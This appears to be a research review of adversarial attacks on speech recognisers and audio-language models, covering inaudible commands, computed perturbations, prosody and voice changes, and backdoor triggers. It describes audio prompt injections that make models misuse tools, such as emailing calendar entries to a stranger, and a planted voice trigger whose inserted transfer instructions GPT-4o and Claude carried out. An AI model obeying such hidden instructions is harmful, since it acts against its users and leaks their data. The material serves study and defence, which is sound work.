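Zhang and colleagues tested seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device. They used inaudible commands to start a FaceTime call, switch a phone to airplane mode and operate the navigation system of an Audi. Each type of attack worked on at least one system.

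As with a command in a cloned voice, the recogniser makes no mistake. It correctly transcribes a somewhat distorted recording of a command, so training it on more varied voices would not help. Abdullah and colleagues say that ultrasound is easy to filter out, but a filter placed after the microphone would not work, because the audible copy already exists by then. The weakness is in the hardware, so DolphinAttack reveals little about how human and machine recognition of speech differ.

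### Retests on newer systems

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried the black-box method from 2016 and three of the distortions from 2019 on newer commercial systems. They sent ten sounds of each kind as files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also played the sounds from a loudspeaker half a metre away from five voice assistants: Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. The table shows the total successes.

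| Distortion | Transcription services, as files (out of 30) | Assistants, over the air (out of 50) | Intelligibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from features (2016 method) | 28 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Random phases | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Short pieces reversed | 27 | 7 | 0.42 |
| Double speed | 17 | 4 | Not calculated |
| Reversed and double speed | 6 | 0 | Not calculated |

The assistants accepted almost none of the hidden commands, and Siri and Bixby accepted none. Wang and colleagues conclude that commercial systems have become more robust, but the transcription services recognised more than 90% of the rebuilt sounds. The assistants may have done better partly because the sounds were played over the air, which blurs them, and partly because assistants are set to ignore noisy sounds to avoid waking by accident.

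Those settings also affect the assistants' owners. When Wang and colleagues played recordings of the owner's wake phrase with white noise 5 decibels below it, Google's assistant responded 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never. Siri and Bixby were also the best at resisting hidden commands.

None of the systems recognised a distorted wake phrase, although "OK Google" had been the attack's most successful phrase in 2016. The high counts for the transcription services must therefore come from other commands. Longer commands such as "turn on airplane mode" worked well, which the researchers attribute to the recognisers' use of context.

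A fixed increase in speed seems to hinder machine recognition more than it helps to hide a command from people. At double speed, which people can still follow, the transcription services recognised only 17 of 30 commands. Adding double speed to reversed pieces cut the successes from 27 to 6. Wang and colleagues used one fixed setting, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had chosen the speed separately for each system, so an attacker who tuned the speed in this way might do better.

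The intelligibility score is calculated using STOI, which compares how the loudness of different frequency bands varies in the original and altered recordings. Scores near 1 mean the two are very similar. Wang and colleagues interpret the score of 0.57 for the rebuilt sounds as meaning that people could partly understand them. This agrees with the listening tests of 2016, in which people understood 41% of such commands. The score of 0.42 for the recordings with reversed pieces may understate how well people can understand them, because in older experiments people perfectly understood speech with reversed pieces of that length.

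Only the sounds with random phases had an STOI score near zero, and they were also the only ones that no system transcribed. The newer recognisers may therefore have been recovering speech that people could also partly hear. But STOI measures changes in loudness that recognisers also use, so it could miss other damage that matters only to people. Wang and colleagues did not run a listening test.

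Nobody seems to have retested these sounds in a comparable way on the recognisers of 2025 and 2026. Research on audio-language models has mostly examined other kinds of interference. *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (2024) includes ultrasound, but as noise that might disturb a conversation. In one of its examples, the model SpeechGPT responded to a remark about feelings with a statement about powers of ten.

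An attacker may not need to hide a command from people if no one is listening. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) adds plainly spoken instructions to recordings that a model has to assess. In one example, the model rated the emotion in a fearful sentence as 1. When a voice in the recording added that this was the benchmark for a score of 5, the model gave it a 5. Anyone who played the recording would have heard the instruction, but a company that uses such a model to score thousands of calls might never play most of them.

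## Small added sounds that change the transcript

Attackers make most audio adversarial examples by adding a faint, carefully computed sound, called a perturbation, to ordinary speech or music. Unlike a hidden command, the resulting recording can sound normal.

### Computing the sound

Developers train a recogniser by adjusting its weights to make the correct transcripts more probable. An attacker who has the complete model can keep the weights fixed and adjust the recording instead. For each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, software calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the attacker's text more probable. It then changes all the samples a little and repeats the calculation, often thousands of times.

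Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this method to make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's CTC recogniser, write any sentence they chose. The best earlier attack of this kind had managed only text that sounded similar to the real words. They wrote the problem as:

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

- x is the original recording and δ is the added sound, so the recogniser receives x + δ.
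- |δ|² is the sum of the squares of all the added samples. Minimising it keeps the added sound quiet overall.
- ℓ(x + δ, t) is the loss for the chosen text t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The loss is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 0.69 for one in two.
- c sets how much the search cares about the text compared with quietness.
- dBₓ(δ) is the level of the loudest added sample relative to the loudest sample in the recording, and τ is the most the attacker allows.

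The search starts with a high limit on how loud the added sound can be. Each time it finds a sound that changes the transcript, it lowers the limit and tries again, until it can no longer find one.

Carlini and Wagner tried to change the transcript of each of 100 Common Voice recordings to each of ten wrong sentences. Every attack succeeded, meaning that the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly. On average, the added sound's peak amplitude was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth as large. The SNR, which compares averages instead of peaks, was probably lower than 31 decibels, because speech has high peaks and the added sound is spread fairly evenly.

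Other goals needed more or less sound.

| Goal | Average level of the added sound |
|---|---|
| Replace a spoken sentence with another | −31 dB |
| Make classical music produce a sentence | −20 dB |
| Produce 50 letters a second, the most the model can output | −18 dB |
| Make speech produce no text | Below −45 dB |

Removing words is the easiest change to make to a transcript. This may partly explain why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target text and keep those that do.

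The formula also makes the added sound louder than necessary. The recogniser outputs the chosen text as soon as that text is more probable than any other, but the loss keeps falling after that, so the search keeps strengthening letters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner's second version stopped strengthening each letter once it was the most probable, which lowered the average level to −38 decibels. These quieter sounds worked reliably only with the simplest decoding method, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame.

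### Why random noise does less harm

A quiet perturbation can change the transcript because its thousands of tiny changes all push the output the same way. Let gᵢ be the change in the loss per unit change in audio sample i. If no sample may change by more than ε, the loss can change by at most roughly ε Σ|gᵢ|. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the loss typically changes by only ε √(Σgᵢ²).

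If all 16,000 samples in a second matter equally, the chosen changes have an effect of 16,000εg and random noise has an effect of about 126εg. Random noise would therefore need about 126 times the amplitude, which is 42 decibels louder, to have the same effect.

The calculation assumes that the effects of small changes add up, as in a linear model. Carlini and Wagner found that this is true only near the original recording. A single step in the best direction could garble a transcript, but the loss soon stopped falling and never got low enough to produce a chosen sentence, so a targeted attack has to recalculate the direction many times.

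### Hiding the sound under the speech

Carlini and Wagner describe their altered recordings as more than 99.9% similar to the originals. People can often hear the difference, however, because the limit on the added sound's amplitude is the same in pauses as in loud vowels.

A loud sound can make quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz raises the level at which a tone at 1,100 Hz becomes audible. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail below this threshold. An attacker can use the same threshold to decide where to add sound.

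In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used hearing thresholds from MP3 to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combined a neural network with older components. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you". Computing the added sound for a ten-second recording took less than two minutes. No listener in their tests understood the hidden texts, and listeners understood the original speech as well as they did without the added sound.

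The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases, but only when the added sound could exceed the thresholds. In one set of tests on speech, the word error rate measured against the attacker's text was 2% with no thresholds, 36% when the sound could exceed them by up to 20 decibels, and 138% when it had to stay below them. Music hid the added sound better than speech did.

Schönherr and colleagues first worked out which parts of the recording best suited each sound of the target text. Compared with spacing the text evenly, this reduced the WER from 64% to 36% and made the noise less audible.

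In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) replaced the size of the added sound in the formula with a penalty based on masking. The penalty averages max(p − θ, 0) over all frequencies, where p is the level of the added sound and θ is the masking threshold. Sound below the threshold adds no penalty, so the search can use any amount of it. The search first found a fairly quiet sound that worked, then moved its energy to where the speech would mask it.

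Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo, an encoder-decoder speech recogniser. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the chosen sentence, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. They then asked people recruited online to listen through headphones.

| Listeners' judgement | Original | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
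| Thought the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard one clip at a time, the difference between the masked version and the original was not statistically significant. When they heard both, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The masked sounds are therefore hard to notice but not inaudible, and someone who receives only the altered recording has no original to compare it with.

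### One sound for many recordings

All these attacks need a new calculation for every recording, which rules out attacking live speech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues looked for a single sound that would disrupt almost any speech. Their program went through up to 5,000 recordings. Whenever the current sound failed to garble a recording, the program made the smallest change to the sound that would garble it, then trimmed the result to the loudness limit.

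An attack counted as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript changed. On DeepSpeech, an added sound about nine seconds long succeeded on 89% of recordings it had not been fitted to, at an average level of −32 decibels. Random noise with the same peak level was much less effective. The attack was untargeted, but it could stop live captions from working, for example.

Neekhara and colleagues also tried the sounds on a second recogniser, based on a network called WaveNet, without adapting them to it.

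| Average level | Success on DeepSpeech (%) | Success on the WaveNet recogniser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72 | 27 |
| −32 dB | 89 | 42 |
| −30 dB | 88 | 63 |

The two recognisers evidently share some weaknesses, but the attacker needs a louder sound to exploit them in a model that was not used in the search. Targeted attacks, which must cause one particular mistake, should transfer less well.

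### Why rooms and loudspeakers get in the way

The search stops at the quietest added sound that produces the chosen text, so a slight further change to the recording can stop the attack from working. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise was enough to do this, even when it was so faint that the recogniser still transcribed ordinary speech correctly. The search can allow for noise in advance, but this made their added sound about 10 decibels louder. Allowing for MP3 compression made it about 15 decibels louder.

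A room changes the sound more than faint noise does. The microphone picks up the direct sound and many delayed copies reflected from walls and furniture:

y(n) = Σ h(k) · x′(n − k)

Here x′ is the altered recording, y is what reaches the microphone, and h(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. A copy that arrives 5 milliseconds late partly cancels a 100 Hz tone, because it is half a cycle out of step, but strengthens a 200 Hz tone. Loudspeakers and microphones also make some frequencies stronger relative to others. Speech usually survives because its cues are spread over many frequencies and frames, but a perturbation's effect may depend on the exact balance between them.

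When Qin and colleagues simulated playing sounds over the air in different rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's sounds nor their own masked ones ever produced the chosen sentence. They then searched for new sounds, passing the recording through a different simulated room at each step so that each sound had to work in many rooms. In 100 new simulated rooms, these sounds succeeded 63% to 65% of the time.

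Masking the sounds as well reduced the success rate to about 50%, and that figure may exclude the 19% of sounds that stopped working when masked. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked versions and all of the unmasked ones, compared with 6% of the originals. Qin and colleagues did not get their sounds to work in a real room.

Other attacks did work through a real loudspeaker, but the added sounds were more noticeable. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in songs, where listeners expect a dense mixture of sounds and may blame any oddity on the recording. Qin and colleagues describe the change to the music as significant. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma also succeeded over the air in 2018, but only with phrases of two or three words, and in one case the added sound was stronger than the original audio. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) extended over-the-air attacks to commercial voice devices whose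 models the attacker can't inspect. Playing the sound across a room therefore doesn't reliably stop an attack, though it makes a long, inaudible, targeted one very difficult.

### Attacks on Whisper

Whisper copes unusually well with noise and altered voices, but this doesn't protect it from small added sounds computed to change its transcript. Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj made this point in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness* (2022), which Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) as evidence that Whisper remains highly vulnerable.

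In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Vyas Raina and colleagues described a universal attack on Whisper. They computed a sound that makes Whisper write nothing when an attacker puts it before a recording, instead of over the speech. In a later paper, Raina and Mark Gales used similar sounds to control Whisper's output in other ways. When Liao and colleagues repeated the muting attack on Whisper small, the WER on audiobooks rose from 4.8% to 99.5%.

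Liao and colleagues' own attack generates a complete new version of the speech instead of adding a separate sound to it. It first converts the speech into the internal features of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech without transcripts. A search then alters these features slightly to make the correct transcript less probable, and a vocoder turns them back into speech in which the words sound slightly different.

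They ran the search on Whisper small and played the same recordings to other recognisers.

| Recogniser | WER on the altered speech (%) |
|---|---|
| Whisper small, used in the search | 75.4 |
| Whisper large | 53.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1 |
| HuBERT | 39.8 |

The attack transferred much better than its rivals. On other models, its WER averaged 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest alternative. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the features, which describe speech in a way that many recognisers share, whereas changes to individual samples exploit the details of one model. When the researchers rebuilt the speech with the vocoder but didn't try to mislead the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder isn't responsible for the errors.

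Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. When they transcribed the altered speech, their word error rate was 5.47%.

The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker. Liao and colleagues played 100 sentences spoken by three people in a room and recorded them again with smartphones. The recogniser's WER was 7.45% on the unaltered sentences and 78.23% on the altered ones. The changes probably survive playback because they resemble differences in pronunciation, which a room preserves along with the rest of the speech.

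However, the attack was untargeted, which is much easier than the targeted attack that Qin and colleagues attempted in simulated rooms. The microphone also faced the loudspeaker, and the volume stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore does not show how well an attacker could make a recogniser output a chosen command from across a noisy room.

### Ordinary changes and attacks on the same models

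Speech Robust Bench tests the same models on ordinary alterations and on attacks, so it can show whether models that handle one poorly also handle the other poorly. For every recording, Shah and colleagues searched for an added sound that would make each model's transcript as wrong as possible, with signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) limits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 decibels.

The models ranked in nearly the opposite order under attack as under ordinary changes. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 had done badly on altered pitch and speed, but it lost the least accuracy under attack. Its WER rose by 31.1 percentage points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2 and 69.1 for NVIDIA's larger Parakeet transducer. These figures are averages over two collections, which gave very different results.

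| Recogniser | Rise in WER, audiobooks | Rise in WER, TED talks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT extra-large | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |

On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v2 scored the same, so the reversal comes entirely from the TED talks. It is unclear why wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT would resist attacks so much better there, since both had their final training on audiobooks and make more mistakes on unaltered TED talks than on unaltered audiobooks. The search for attacks may have worked badly on these models with these recordings, which would produce the same low figure as a robust model.

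It therefore matters whether the researchers put equal effort into attacking each model. They used the same loudness limits for all of them, but their description of the attack doesn't give the number of search steps. They also attacked each model through its own training loss. A CTC loss covers the whole transcript at once, while the loss for an encoder-decoder model normally scores each piece of text as if all the earlier pieces were correct. In use, the decoder continues from its own mistakes, so one early error can cause many wrong words in the rest of the sentence.

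Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models resist attacks better than encoder-decoder models. But the larger CTC version of Parakeet lost 71.2 points, more than Whisper large-v2, so the good results may be specific to the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families rather than general to CTC models.

The effect of a universal attack on Whisper depends heavily on the method, so one weak result doesn't show that Whisper resists universal attacks in general. When Shah and colleagues used the method of Neekhara and colleagues, Whisper small's WER on audiobooks rose by only 8.3 points. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the muting attack, which Raina and colleagues designed specifically for Whisper, raised it by almost 95 points.

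Even without the reversal, the audiobook results suggest that tolerance of ordinary changes gives little protection against attacks. Judging by the benchmark's scores, white noise raised the WER by about three points for Whisper large-v2 and by more than 20 for wav2vec 2.0 large. The noise was 10 decibels stronger at each level than the attacks were allowed to be, yet the attacks raised both models' WER by about 44 points. Whisper has learned to ignore random noise, but an attacker can search for other sounds that still cause errors.

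Within the Whisper family, however, larger models are more robust to both altered voices and attacks. On audiobooks, attacks raised the WER by 96.7 points for the base model, 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2, and the models rank in the same order on altered voices. Errors on altered voices and vulnerability to attack may therefore share some causes, such as too small a model, without being the same weakness.

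### Instructions hidden in audio for language models

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack that uses computed changes to recordings to control audio-language models. The paper assumes that the attacker can alter a recording but not the user's instructions. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a podcast without knowing that a third party has tampered with the file.

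The method follows the same principle as Carlini and Wagner's, but the chosen text is part of the model's reply. If the reply begins by agreeing to download a file, for example, the model tends to continue as if the user had asked for that. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the search has to find a sound that works with many instructions. The search also increases the model's attention to the recording relative to the user's request. Attacks fitted to one pair of instructions succeeded with new ones only 18% to 65% of the time, while the full method succeeded much more often.

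The attack also disguises its changes as echoes by altering the reverberation of each short stretch of the recording, which sounds more natural than added hiss.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They tried to make the models claim to have heard nothing, refuse harmless requests, state falsehoods, pass on phishing links, adopt a different personality or misuse tools such as email. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user instructions that were not used in the search.

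SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a vocabulary of 1,000 units, so many small changes to the audio probably disappear. Two other models also convert sound into units, but they have vocabularies of more than 16,000 and were as vulnerable as the rest.

The researchers tested whether attacks could make three models misuse tools. In the most demanding attack, the model had to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to a stranger. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with Ultravox, 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% with Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

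Longer recordings were harder to attack. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of each clip from company earnings calls to make Google's small Gemma-3n model respond that it heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time in one-minute clips but only 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised the rate to 89%.

The search needs the model's weights, but many companies publish the weights of models they also offer as paid services. Chen and colleagues computed sounds on downloaded copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, then sent them to the commercial versions. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 sounds that had worked on the local copy. Success rates ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's service and from 52% to 97% on Mistral's.

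The sounds made for Voxtral Mini also worked on the larger Voxtral Small, but only 14% to 65% of the time. The two models are closely related, with the same audio encoder but different language models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack transfers poorly between model families. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could control a service such as Gemini, whose weights Google doesn't publish.

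It is also unclear how noticeable the attack is. Chen and colleagues report an average SNR of at least 28.6 decibels, but they compared the altered clips with originals that already had an ordinary echo added, so the figure leaves out the echo, which a listener might hear. They relied on computed measures of sound quality and ran no listening test. They also supplied all the recordings as files, so the attack may not work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

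Simple defences gave little protection. Warning Voxtral Mini about hidden instructions and showing it an example lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. This check rarely caught false refusals or claims of hearing nothing, because such replies look like ordinary failures.

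A detector that examined the model's attention worked much better, because the attack draws attention away from the user's request. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then reduced the attack's effect on the model's attention, as an attacker who knew about the detector might do. This lowered the detection rate to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

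## Pitch, speed and voice changes used as attacks

An attack can be audible and still go unnoticed. People speak faster, higher or more excitedly from one moment to the next, so a listener who hears such a change has little reason to suspect anything. An attacker can look for a change that makes a recogniser fail. Abdullah and colleagues sped up hidden commands to stop people from understanding the words, whereas attacks on voice and rhythm are meant to keep every word understandable to people while making the recogniser get them wrong.

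### The size of an audible change

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the usual measure for a small added sound, compares two recordings sample by sample, so it is useless for judging changes of pitch or timing. If software speeds up a recording by 1%, few people would notice, but a component at 200 Hz moves to 202 Hz and is half a cycle out of step with the original after a quarter of a second. Subtracting the original at that point leaves a wave with twice the original's amplitude. Over a longer stretch, the SNR averages about −3 decibels, the same as if someone had added noise with twice the power of the speech.

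These attacks therefore need a limit based on what people hear. Let G(x, p) be the recording x after a voice change with settings p, D the recogniser's transcript, o what a person hears and t the attacker's text. The attacker looks for settings that satisfy

D(G(x, p)) = t and o(G(x, p)) = o(x), with G(x, p) still sounding natural.

This is the same excess sensitivity as in an ordinary error on a pitch-shifted sentence, except that someone has searched for it.

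An attacker who changes the voice also has far fewer values to adjust, perhaps only one or a few, compared with 16,000 per second for an added sound. The attacker can try different values and read the transcripts without knowing the model's weights. But a few settings can produce only a limited range of transcripts, so it is hard to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence.

### Removing the faint parts of speech

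*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an untargeted attack that splits a recording into components, such as the frequencies of a Fourier transform, removes those below a threshold strength and recombines the rest. The threshold is the attack's main setting. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". The preprint presents the method as a way for dissidents to evade automated telephone surveillance.

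In the final version, Abdullah and colleagues tested six speech recognisers (two from Google, Facebook's Wit, two versions of DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx) and Microsoft's speaker identification service. They attacked five of the recognisers with recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, and each failed on at least 85% of the words within 15 attempts per word. Google's model for telephone calls was harder to fool than its ordinary one, which the researchers attribute to training on noisy audio.

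When a single speech sound in a sentence was altered, for about 31 milliseconds on average, the errors often spread to other words. Vowels were the most vulnerable. After one such change, Google's recogniser transcribed "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple".

To test whether people could still understand the altered speech, the researchers had 61 people transcribe a one-minute conversation heard over the telephone. The listeners got 98% of the unaltered samples right and 90% of the altered ones. The researchers conclude that the attack doesn't hinder understanding, because the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 0.01 threshold they had chosen in advance (p = 0.024). But it would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, and a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. Their breakdown by voice also gives a different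 figure for the altered samples, with 56 of 61 correct for a male voice and all 61 for a female one, which averages 96% rather than 90%.

By either figure, the attack had little effect on listeners. But the listeners had the context of a conversation to help them, while the recognisers' 85% failure rate comes from isolated words. Testing people and recognisers on the same recordings would be a fairer comparison.

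The evidence that the attack transfers between systems is also indirect. The researchers estimate that sounds made for Google's telephone model would fool the other four recognisers 42% to 87% of the time. They calculated these probabilities from the amount of distortion needed to fool each system, without testing the sounds on the other four.

They say the attack works because recognisers have learned to depend on faint components that people ignore. The usual processing may contribute, because it takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Reducing a band's energy from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers its natural logarithm by 4.6, the same as reducing it from 100 to 1. Removing a sound so faint that people don't notice its absence can therefore change the mel-spectrogram as much as removing most of a loud one. Ordinary alterations can leave similar gaps by accident. For example, slowing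 a recording down leaves them in the highest bands.

### Changing rhythm and pitch contour

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gained more control over the transcript by changing prosody, the rhythm, loudness and melody of speech. A neural network rebuilds a spoken sentence with new prosody while trying to preserve the original voice. A search program sends the result to the recogniser, reads the transcript and adjusts the prosody. It favours versions that an automatic quality measure rates as natural and whose transcripts sound like the attacker's phrase.

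Yu and colleagues took 500 recordings from Common Voice and tried to alter each one so that it would be transcribed as five other phrases, one at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly.

| Recogniser | Success (%) | Average queries to the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7 | 1,386 |
| Google | 81.8 | 1,149 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2 | 1,067 |
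| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3 | 1,275 |
| iFlytek | 90.6 | 908 |

The average success rate was 84.9%. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) repeated the attack on another copy of DeepSpeech 2 and got 87.6%.

Yu and colleagues also had 168 people transcribe short clips and rate their quality and naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Clips | Listeners' WER (%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2.2 | 3.77 |
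| Changed prosody | 4.7 | 3.58 |
| Added sound, Carlini and Wagner's method | 18.8 | 1.89 |

The changed speech sounded nearly as natural as the original, though each listener heard only four clips of each kind. People misheard almost one word in five in the clips with added sound. Those clips seem unusually noisy, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of changing prosody.

The attack survived playback through a loudspeaker better than an earlier black-box attack that adds sound. At half a metre it worked 57% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier attack. At two metres the rates were 30% and 5%. Room acoustics that distort a finely computed sound leave the length of a vowel or the rising pitch of a sentence mostly intact.

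Changing prosody can't easily turn one word into a completely different one. The attack generally worked best when the attacker's phrase shared many sounds with the spoken words, although the researchers got "like who" transcribed as "what's wrong". Wang and colleagues found that examples made for Google's service also worked on some other commercial systems, and sometimes on Samsung's assistant Bixby. They too note that the malicious phrase has to resemble the words people hear.

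It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from prosody. The neural network rebuilds the entire recording, so the search may find settings that distort a consonant. Listeners made about twice as many errors on the changed speech as on the original, which suggests that some words became less clear.

Later work combines voice changes with added sound. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2024 study of audio style transfer, the attacker poses as a service that changes the speed or pitch of people's recordings. Customers expect them to sound different, but the service also adds a faint computed sound that causes errors. Changes to a voice can also affect whether an audio-language model refuses a request.

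### Pitch and timbre as planted triggers

Kenansville and SMACK exploit weaknesses that a recogniser already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a weakness during training. The model then behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, which makes it give the output the attacker chose.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, used raised pitch and converted timbre as backdoor triggers. They altered a small share of the training recordings and relabelled those recordings as the word "left". The networks had to choose from 10 or 30 command words, which is much simpler than transcribing speech.

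Raising the pitch by one semitone triggered the wrong answer in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the network, and raising it by seven semitones did so in 82% to 89%. A change of one semitone is well within the ordinary differences between speakers, which makes it hard for a network to distinguish from normal speech. Combining a raised pitch with a short high tone, hidden under the loudest part of the word, worked in 90% to 97% of cases. Converting the speaker's timbre worked in 92% to almost 100%.

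Accuracy on unaltered recordings fell by less than one percentage point. Those recordings come from many speakers, some of whom must have high voices, so a naturally high voice rarely set off the trigger. Yet networks trained on raised pitch plus the tone still gave the wrong answer 65% to 71% of the time on recordings with raised pitch but no tone. They may have learned to detect traces of the pitch-shifting software, or an unusual combination of pitch and formants, instead of high pitch itself.

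Ten listeners judged 98% of the pitch-altered clips and all of the timbre-converted clips natural, though they heard only five of each. Further training on clean recordings weakened both triggers, but each still worked more than 45% of the time.

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses rhythm as a trigger, and argues that triggers based on pitch, timbre or rhythm are harder to notice than added noise because these properties already vary so much in training data. *Speed Master* uses playback speed to mislead networks that identify speakers. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) continues the research on timbre triggers and also attacks speech classifiers.

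### One person's voice as the trigger

A converted voice also contains traces of software, so the timbre experiments don't show whether someone's natural voice can be a trigger. Antipov's *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello', and the AI heard 'transfer 5,000 dollars'"), published by the news site SecurityLab on 22 October 2026, reports that a natural voice can be one. The article draws on *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London. Its main figures match the paper's, but Antipov also says the researchers advise confirming payments through a separate channel. Their discussion of the results doesn't contain this advice.

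The attacker in this scenario can retrain a recogniser before someone else uses it but can't alter the recordings it later receives. Krčo and colleagues first trained recognisers to distinguish speakers as well as transcribe them, then trained the same recognisers to write "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke and to transcribe everyone else normally. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech, and tested the models on real clips from other recording sessions.

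Whisper medium output the planted phrase for 90.2% of her clips and NVIDIA's Parakeet for 97.0%. Whisper also output it for 1.7% of clips of other people, while Parakeet never did so on that test. With four other actors as targets, the attack's average success rate on Whisper was only 50% to 68%. Similar voices could also set off the trigger. When Naomi Watts was the target, Whisper output the phrase for 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

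The retrained Whisper was also less accurate for other speakers. Its WER on FLEURS, a standard collection of read sentences, rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, so a careful buyer might notice a problem. Parakeet's rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%, so a benchmark that didn't include the target's voice would give little sign of its backdoor.

The trigger seems to depend more on timbre than on rhythm. When a program disguised the timbre of the voices but kept their rhythm and intonation, Whisper's response to Dev Patel's voice fell from 55% to 7%, and its response to Naomi Watts's voice fell from 66% to 3%. When the training included disguised recordings, the trigger worked on disguised voices too.

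In another experiment, for 93.2% of Dench's clips, the retrained Whisper transcribed her words and added an instruction to transfer money. The researchers passed the transcripts to GPT-4o and three versions of Claude, which controlled a simulated bank account. Each model carried out between 48% and 82% of the transfers. The models received the instruction as part of the user's message, so they had no direct evidence that Dench hadn't said it. The paper's abstract gives 96.9% for inserted instructions and a maximum of 87.5% for completed transfers, neither of which matches its detailed results.

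AudioHijack also makes a model follow instructions that the user never gave, but it has to alter the recording. Here the recording is unaltered and the fault is in the model. Further training on ordinary speech almost removed the fault from Whisper, leaving the attack with a success rate of at most 2.3%. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, further training on parliamentary speeches only reduced the attack's average success rate with two targets from 46.5% to 32.5%.

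A recogniser can produce the same transcript for every speaker and still retain information about who is speaking. Even in a version of Whisper that had not been trained to distinguish speakers, a simple classifier could identify the target speaker from the encoder's output with about 98% accuracy. Tolerance of different voices therefore doesn't prevent this attack, because an attacker can train the model to use information that doesn't normally affect its transcripts.

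### Average and worst cases

Most robustness tests measure average performance over alterations that weren't chosen to cause errors, but an attacker needs only one alteration that works. Suppose a recogniser has a 5% chance of failing on each of 20 versions of a sentence, all with equally small changes of pitch and rhythm. If the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one version fails. Failures on the same sentence tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

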